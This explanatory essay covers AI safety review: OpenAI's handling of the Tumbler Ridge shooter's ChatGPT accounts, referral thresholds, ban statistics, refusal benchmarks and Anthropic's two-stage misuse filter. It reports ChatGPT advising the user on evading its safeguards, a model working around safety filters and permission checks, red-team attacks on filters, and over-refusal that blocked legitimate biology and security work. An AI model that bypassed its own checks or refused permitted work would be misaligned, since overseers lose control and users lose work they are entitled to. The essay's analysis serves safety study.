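On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). About 25 people were injured (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

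OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described gun violence scenarios over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company decided against it because the case did not meet its threshold at the time, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

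Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. She seems to have used it for months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that a December court filing by OpenAI, in a passage about changes from autumn 2025, describes her telling ChatGPT that she disliked its newer updates.

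According to the same filing, ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. But Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Even if every refusal worked, it only kept information from her and alerted nobody. A filter could reasonably flag a long run of refusals, though the total does not show how many came after the ban.

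So detection worked in June 2025 but failed afterwards. The dispute is mostly about June, when staff reviewed the conversations and disagreed about what to do.

The managers may have applied their rule correctly. The attack came almost eight months later, so in June it probably was not imminent in any ordinary sense. If so, the fault lay in the rule, which required an imminent threat even though the company was about to ban the user and would then be unable to monitor her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account to the police.

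O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so some of these changes came before the killings. If the looser criteria were already in force, applying them to recent bans could have brought the case to the police in time. O'Leary does not mention any such review in the letter. She promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violent activity.

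Outsiders cannot easily judge the June decision fairly, because anyone who reads the conversations now knows what happened next. A fair test would also include the other users whose conversations worried OpenAI's staff just as much but who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published how many there were. A report in June also might not have prevented an attack the following February.

### What the courts may decide

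Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven lawsuits in California, accusing OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the conversations. In September 2026, 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, announced that they were suing too. British Columbia sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it added that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a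 patient threatens an identifiable person. A few days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed, so the public may soon be able to see what the reviewers saw. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI is contesting an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

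If a ruling against OpenAI required companies to warn the police only about threats their staff had read, a company could reduce its liability by reading less. A duty based on what a reasonable monitoring system would have found would avoid this, but a court would then have to decide what counts as reasonable, with hardly any published figures on how well such systems work.

### Where to set the threshold

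OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day, or about one for every 6 million weekly users. OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, so it is unclear from this number whether the new criteria led to more referrals. It also did not disclose how many referrals concerned a specific target or led to an arrest.

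In one case that led to an arrest, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. The former girlfriend had saved the harassing messages he sent her, so the police had independent evidence. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today.

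A second case is still in dispute. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's messages. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge threats in context, and police need that context too. Without the replies, an investigator may be unable to tell a plan from a role-play or see whether the chatbot encouraged the user.

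The main argument against lowering the threshold is that most of the additional reports would be about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and 10 of these users would go on to attack someone. Reporting the 800 most worrying accounts, roughly OpenAI's current rate, might include six of the ten attackers. Reporting all 10,000 would include the other four, but would take 9,200 more reports, or 2,300 for each additional attacker.

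These numbers are invented, but the right threshold does depend partly on what the police do with a report. If each report leads to a discreet check that takes an officer an hour, a chance to prevent a school shooting may justify 2,300 hours of police time. If each one sends armed officers to someone's home, 2,300 visits could do serious harm, as the armed response to a bag of Doritos in Baltimore County suggests. Many weak reports could also delay the police in reaching an urgent one. An AI company does not control how the police respond and may not even learn what they did.

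Reporting also affects people who are never reported. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves and hide that they need help. Self-censorship would also weaken detection, since a filter can flag only what people write. But the Florida man kept writing for two months, so at least some dangerous users do not censor themselves. The article also points out that US law lets companies disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific standard for when they should, so each company decides where to draw the line.

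OpenAI can respond to more cases without lowering its threshold for calling the police. It may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These measures suit a user in crisis better than one whose family is the target. Police who are already worried about a person can also ask OpenAI for data in an emergency. Government agencies made only 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the previous six months they made ten, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one.

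The behavioural experts could in principle help OpenAI report more dangerous people without making more false reports, by helping it distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones. More flexible criteria alone would mostly lower the threshold for reporting, which would also increase false reports. To find out which has happened, OpenAI would need to learn from the police how its referrals turned out.

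### What bans and appeals can show

Account bans are far more common than referrals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the number Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The last three rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
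| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Reversals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The 10.6% probably overstates the share of bans that were mistakes, because someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone running a fraud scheme. The share of all bans that Anthropic reversed, 0.37%, is probably too low an estimate, because many wrongly banned people may open an account with another company instead of appealing.

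If Anthropic reverses only bans that were wrong, the number of reversals is

*W* × *s* × *g*,

where *W* is the number of wrong bans, *s* the share of those that users appeal, and *g* the share of those appeals that succeed. If everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrong bans, or 0.4% of the total. If only a tenth appealed and half of those won, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. The published figures fit both.

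None of these percentages is a false-alarm rate, which is the number of wrong bans divided by the number of acceptable accounts. Even someone who knew the true share of bans that were wrong could infer little from it about an ordinary user's risk of losing an account.

The share of appeals that succeed tripled, and one possible reason is that Anthropic banned people less carefully as the number of bans grew. Alternatively, one faulty filter may have banned thousands of people whom Anthropic later reinstated together, or the staff who handle appeals may have become more lenient. Some appeals decided in 2026 may concern bans from 2025.

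The 11.4 million bans are not a count of dangerous users, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it does not offer the service, and one person can hold many accounts. Anthropic does not report how many bans fall under each rule or how many a person reviewed. The total averages about 63,000 bans a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take roughly 650 reviewers every day, so software alone probably decides many of them. If people handle the appeals, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at one of those bans.

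### Why the catch rate is missing

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of harmful conversations that this process catches overall. When harm is rare, a random audit may have to cover millions of conversations to estimate how much the filter missed, and nearly all of them would be private exchanges that gave no cause for suspicion. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user data for good reason, but those limits also make it difficult to audit what its filter misses.

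Chatbot conversations are also more private than social network posts, which other people can see and report. Usually only the user sees a threatening message to a chatbot, so if the filter misses the message, it may go undetected until the user acts on it.

A company could instead plant test cases, as airports do, by having staff pose as dangerous users on test accounts. No real user would lose any privacy. The results would show how many test cases the filter missed and how many of the flagged ones the reviewers failed to escalate. They would apply only to the kinds of danger the testers thought of. Companies may also hesitate to publish them, since a low catch rate would help people trying to evade the system and lawyers suing the company.

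OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the reports will cover how well the safeguards work and include anonymised examples, but OpenAI has not committed to any particular metric. Results from test accounts and the outcomes of past referrals would be better evidence of whether review works than another total.

### Child-safety reports and the EU's rules

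OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it reports suspected child abuse about 300 times as often as it refers possible violence to the police. This ratio does not measure how common the two problems are, because an image of child abuse is already a crime and software can often match it to a known file, whereas a reviewer has to predict what the author of a violent message will do.

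Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the same period, 12,614 (84%) came from matching files to known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 concerned other forms of exploitation, such as grooming, where reviewers would have to interpret a conversation.

The totals count reports, not offenders or victims. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the totals include supplements to earlier reports. NCMEC reviews the reports before sending them to the police, which gives child-safety reports an outside check. OpenAI sends its referrals about violence directly to law enforcement, though in the Florida and Brazilian cases the FBI passed them on.

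In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes automated systems "supplemented by human oversight" but puts the statistics in separate data files. It also explains counting rules that could easily mislead a reader. OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions, and it reports warnings under suspensions of service.

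The response times also need careful reading. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median response time of one hour, and two others have a single notice each, which took 50 and 60 hours. The category's figure would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI dealt with at least half of the notices within an hour.

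An error rate based on users' complaints would have the same weakness as Anthropic's appeals. It could reveal some wrongful restrictions, but users whose harmful activity went unpunished have no reason to complain.

### Conversations that no reviewer can read

Staff can review only conversations that the company can see and keep. Some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from storing their prompts and answers. A filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but reviewers cannot read it afterwards. They also cannot look for patterns over several weeks, which OpenAI says is one of their main contributions.

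Where another company runs the service, the developer may see even less. Anthropic says it scans for child abuse material on its "first-party services", meaning those it operates itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer then normally sees none of the conversations and has no account to close. Whoever runs the model can set up a filter and hire reviewers, but people who want to misuse it won't do that.

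Developers can help well-meaning operators do their own checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced a new detection tool and practical guidance for other developers. This extends filtering beyond OpenAI's own products, but someone else still has to review what the tool finds.

Stricter review on one service could also push some users to services that review less, which would limit what any single company can achieve by being stricter. Van Rootselaar only needed a second account, but someone determined to avoid detection could switch to a model running on their own computer. This objection is weaker in cases like the one in Florida, where the user seems to have made no effort to hide.

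### Harm to the reviewers

Reading flagged conversations can harm reviewers. An effective filter removes most of the harmless material, so much of what they read contains threats, abuse and despair. Social media companies have faced this problem for years. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Distress could also make review less accurate, since a reviewer who dreads the next conversation may skim it, and experienced staff may leave. Shorter shifts and rotation protect reviewers but make it harder for one person to follow a user's behaviour over time. Hash matching has a clearer benefit, because software can recognise a known image without anyone looking at it again. For threats of violence, someone still has to read enough of the conversation to judge whether the user means them.

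## Refusals and automated filters compared with human review

Refusals and automated filters work without anyone reading the conversation, so they spare reviewers much of this material and respond faster than a person could. They also make different mistakes from people and from each other.

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests by training it further to follow their policies. Whether it refuses a request depends on how it interprets that request within the conversation.

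A filter has a narrower task. To train one family of filters, Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what to allow and generates artificial training examples from them. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals.

If a user persuades the model that a harmful request is legitimate, a filter can still block the answer. But a filter covers only the categories its developers chose, while a model may decline a new kind of scam that no rule covers. Refusals also offer little protection when the harm starts with the model, such as when an agent deletes files without being asked. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser filters, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic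 monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check to finish a user's task.

### How often models refuse

Anthropic tests refusals with single messages in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some are clearly harmful requests, and others are acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. Refusing an acceptable request is called over-refusal. The September 2026 results below exclude the safeguards, such as filters, that Anthropic adds in its live service. "API" means the model alone, as a developer might build it into a product, and "claude.ai" means Anthropic's chatbot, which adds standing safety instructions.

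| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about one-eleventh as often, but it also began to refuse a few acceptable requests. All four models show this trade-off. If harmless answers count as catches and over-refusals as false alarms, *d′* is about 4.9 for Opus 5 without the instructions and 4.8 with them, and about 4.4 and 4.6 for Sonnet 5. The instructions seem to have made these models more cautious without making them much better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones.

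These *d′* values are very high because the test messages were clear-cut, so they are weak evidence about performance on borderline requests, where the policy is open to dispute. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded strictly, counting many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use, though some health workers would consider that advice useful.

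Models do worse in long conversations. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers 99.3% of the time on the API. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, or 94% with the claude.ai instructions. Length alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 60%, since ten independent answers at 99.3% each would all be harmless 93% of the time. The simulated users also followed tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. Those experts read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

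OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) estimates how often the model would break the company's rules in ordinary use. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without help from other safeguards.

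That still leaves about 4,660 violations per 10 million outputs, for one policy area. This percentage also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because this one covers all traffic, and most users never ask for anything like harassment. If one request in a thousand were harmful and a model handled 5% of those badly, 99.995% of its outputs would be fine.

### A filter in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute and checks everything, while a more accurate second stage checks only what looks suspicious.

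As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The first stage, called a probe, multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange resembles harmful ones from the training examples. The system averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word does not trigger it. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

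If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second-stage score.

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the exchange, even partway through an answer. Because the second stage can clear false alarms, Anthropic can lower the first stage's threshold to catch more.

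The two stages also complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate filter's scores than the scores of two separate filters agreed with each other. The probe uses the model's internal numbers and the other filters use the text, so they are less likely to miss the same dangerous exchanges.

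Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow" deployment, which scores traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computing costs. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%.

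At 10 million exchanges a day, the second stage would receive 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. If people did the second stage's work, each reviewing 200 exchanges a day, the company would need about 2,750 reviewers on duty every day, compared with 51 in the earlier staffing example. One user in 18 would also wait at least 2.4 minutes for an answer, even with no queue. Checking only the 5,000 refusals would take 25 reviewers, who could reverse mistaken refusals but could not catch harmful exchanges that the system had allowed.

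Anthropic paid people to try to get past the filter. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs. The first row shows a recent implementation of the 2025 design.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
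|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found vulnerabilities at the lowest rate in the final system, but they found only one, which is too few for a precise estimate. At the first filter's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The stronger evidence is that about 1,700 hours of testing produced no attack that worked on all eight questions. The paid testers also found no such attack on the two-stage filter without a probe, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

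The measure is also not a miss rate. Most of the 198,000 attempts failed, but someone who finds one attack that works can use it repeatedly. The results apply only to the four kinds of weapon, and the filter provides no protection against fraud, harassment or a threat to shoot someone.

The original version, from 2025, cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier prototype had also resisted thousands of hours of testing, but refused too many acceptable requests. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop is only about a third when measured against the newer implementation in the table, which refused 0.073%, and the two middle designs refused even less.

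### The cost of blocking whole subjects

Anthropic now uses the same two-stage approach for cybersecurity, where harmful requests are harder to separate from acceptable ones because network defenders and attackers may need the same information about a flaw. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead.

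An average refusal rate across all users can hide much higher rates for a few of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests AI models, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. A biologist might find the model almost unusable for work because of filters that a novelist might never notice.

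*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. If the new rules are right and traffic was otherwise similar, at least 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary (a precision of at most 15%). Anthropic may have chosen to accept this, because one missed request about a biological weapon could do far more harm than many needless blocks.

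The cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test. They block defensive work less often than Fable 5's filters did, but more often than Opus 5's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public still gets strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations that apply for access get looser ones.

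On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps the company had taken towards them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic already has staff who review flagged activity, so the pause suggests that it does not expect them to make up for weak filters on a model anyone can use.

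### Human moderators against AI models

People do better than AI models on some tasks. Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep adverts off unsuitable videos, compared human moderators with six AI models on 1,500 videos. The videos were split equally between drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. According to The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025), the human moderators were more accurate, especially where a decision depended on context, but cost almost 40 times as much as the cheapest model.

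The models made some of the same mistakes. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because they associated addiction with drugs. A majority vote among them would not have corrected that error.

Zefr has a commercial interest in the comparison, and its chief AI officer concluded that a mixture of people and AI works best. People also made the reference labels, which may favour human moderators who interpret the policy in the same way. The six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old. AI prices have fallen quickly, so the 40-fold difference in cost is probably out of date too.

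A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment on coding agents, in which an automated filter blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did. Zefr's moderators were only judging videos, while the testers were trying to get coding work done. An organisation should expect more from dedicated reviewers than from users who must approve something before they can continue.

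People also disagree with one another. In *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), two people separately labelled 5,080 YouTube comments as harmful or not, and disagreed on 9%. They settled those cases by discussion, and the study then compared three AI models against the agreed labels.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 3.8% | 88.7% | 2.8 |
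| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5% | 9.5% | 76.7% | 2.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 2.2% | 92.0% | 2.6 |

These models differed more in how readily they flagged a comment than in how well they told harmful comments from harmless ones. All three struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixed languages.

Muminovic did not score the two people, but their error rates can be estimated from the figures. Each comment had only two possible labels, so whenever the two people disagreed, the final label matched exactly one of them. Their error rates therefore add up to 9%, an average of 4.5% each, compared with 7.0% for GPT-4.1. This estimate understates their errors, because they set the standard themselves and any mistake they shared counts as correct. So GPT-4.1, now an old model, was already fairly close in accuracy to an individual human labeller on this task.

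The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use. Muminovic chose videos that attracted a lot of abuse, so 26% of the comments were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, GPT-4.1's precision would fall from 89% to 18%, even if it caught the same share of harmful comments and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones.

Automated filters also commonly confuse a harmful statement with an objection to it. Someone who argues against a hateful claim often has to repeat it, and many platforms allow this "counterspeech" while banning the claim. A filter that often confuses the two would silence people trying to counter abuse. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports tests by Kristina Gligoric's team at Johns Hopkins University in which language models, including the newest commercial ones at the time, failed to tell them apart in at least 15–20%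 of cases. The error rate fell substantially when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

### The three safeguards by criterion

The next table compares the three safeguards. Its last column shows which entries are measured results and which are calculations or judgements. Even the measured results come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the safeguards.

| Criterion | Refusal | Automated filter | Human review | Basis |
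|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | While the model answers | Minutes to days | Design; calculation for people |
| Coverage | Every request to that model | All traffic, but only chosen harms | Whatever staff have time to read | Design; calculation for people |
| Consistency | Weaker in long conversations | Same threshold at all hours | Two labellers disagreed on 9% of comments | Measured for refusals and people |
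| Cost | Little extra per answer | About 1% more computing | Almost 40 times the cheapest model | Measured for filters and people, one study each |
| Context | The conversation | The conversation | Can include account history | Design |
| New kinds of harm | May decline without a specific rule | Weak outside its categories | Can recognise them, but may miss them | Judgement |
| Patterns across conversations | Few, unless given a summary | None, unless built to track them | Visible if the company keeps records | Judgement |
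| Deliberate evasion | 86% of test attacks succeeded in 2025 | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Unknown | Measured for refusals and filters |
| Accountability | Company answers for the training | Company answers for the rules | A person can explain the decision | Judgement |

Human review is slow, but it can compensate for a filter's weakness against deliberate evasion. The one serious vulnerability in the final two-stage filter took a tester about 30 hours to find. A real user who tried for that long might trigger many flags, giving staff time to review and close the account before an attack succeeded. The user could open another account, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, or spread the attempts over several accounts. The chance of stopping such a user is a reason to combine the two safeguards, but it doesn't show that the combination works, because nobody has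 published how often review interrupts these attempts.

Human reviewers have a less certain advantage in detecting new kinds of harm. A reviewer can notice that something is wrong without a rule that describes it, but will rarely see new kinds of harm if a filter for known categories selects what people review. Reviewing a small random sample would help find new problems that are common, and user complaints would help find those that users recognise.

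Developers can also adapt filters faster than before. Dave Willner, formerly OpenAI's head of trust and safety, co-founded a company whose moderation model takes a written policy as part of its input. Staff can change a rule and test it at once, without spending months retraining a filter or teaching thousands of moderators. Someone still has to recognise a new harm before staff can correct the filter.

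Accountability depends partly on whether the people affected trust a decision. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School described several studies since 2022 in which people considered automated moderation less trustworthy than human moderation. In his own team's research, people also preferred human moderators, but AI models could build trust by explaining a decision and helping users understand the rules. People may trust a human moderator who makes more mistakes than an automated system. Still, a user whose account has been closed may reasonably want to talk to someone who can reopen it.

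### The work people do behind filters

With automated filters, people do much of their work on the rules and examples that determine how the filter treats every conversation, rather than on individual conversations. A badly drawn rule can therefore block thousands of biologists, whereas a moderator who misjudges one biology question inconveniences one person.

The people who write the rules have to decide what is acceptable before a case arises. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, because defenders usually have it. Anthropic blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers more often have to rely on. Some researchers study compiled programs for good reasons, and Anthropic accepts that the filter will block them too. A filter can apply this distinction millions of times, but people had to decide that it was worth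 blocking some legitimate research.

People also have to label the hard cases. Past moderation decisions are a convenient source of examples, but training a filter on them can build in their biases. At Sony PlayStation, filters scored positive statements about minority groups as probably discriminatory because most of the old examples mentioning those groups were abusive. According to Bernard, the company used a language model to write more balanced examples and kept people involved at every stage. Incorrect flags fell without a matching rise in missed abuse.

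Testing a filter also takes human effort. Besides the paid attackers, Anthropic's policy experts write the goals and tactics of simulated users and read the resulting transcripts. AI increasingly does the grading. To measure how often its filters blocked purely defensive security work, Anthropic had a language model decide which sessions were defensive. This saves labour, but if the grader and the filter misclassify the same requests, the errors will not show up in the results, so people need to check some of the grader's decisions.

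Regular audits can need fairly few reviewers if they concentrate on the right items. At 10 million exchanges a day, five reviewers could read a random 1,000 of the two-stage filter's 5,000 daily refusals and estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about three percentage points. Misses are harder to find, but reviewers are more likely to find them among the 545,000 exchanges that the probe flags and the second stage clears than in the rest of the traffic. Finding what the probe missed in the other 94.5% would still require known test cases or very large samples.

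Google uses people in a similar way for a feature that shows social media posts in search results. An AI rater checks whether posts are suitable, people validate its decisions, and their feedback improves later ratings. This works only if the people judge independently. If they accept the AI's decisions too readily, as many did in the experiments on AI advice, their approval will reinforce its mistakes.

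Users can appeal a wrong block only if they know it happened. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request during Agents' Last Exam, the system switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the change in a separate log, not in the response. Answering with an older model is less disruptive than refusing, but a user who doesn't notice the switch may just think the answer is poor, and the people who maintain the filter won't hear about the mistake.
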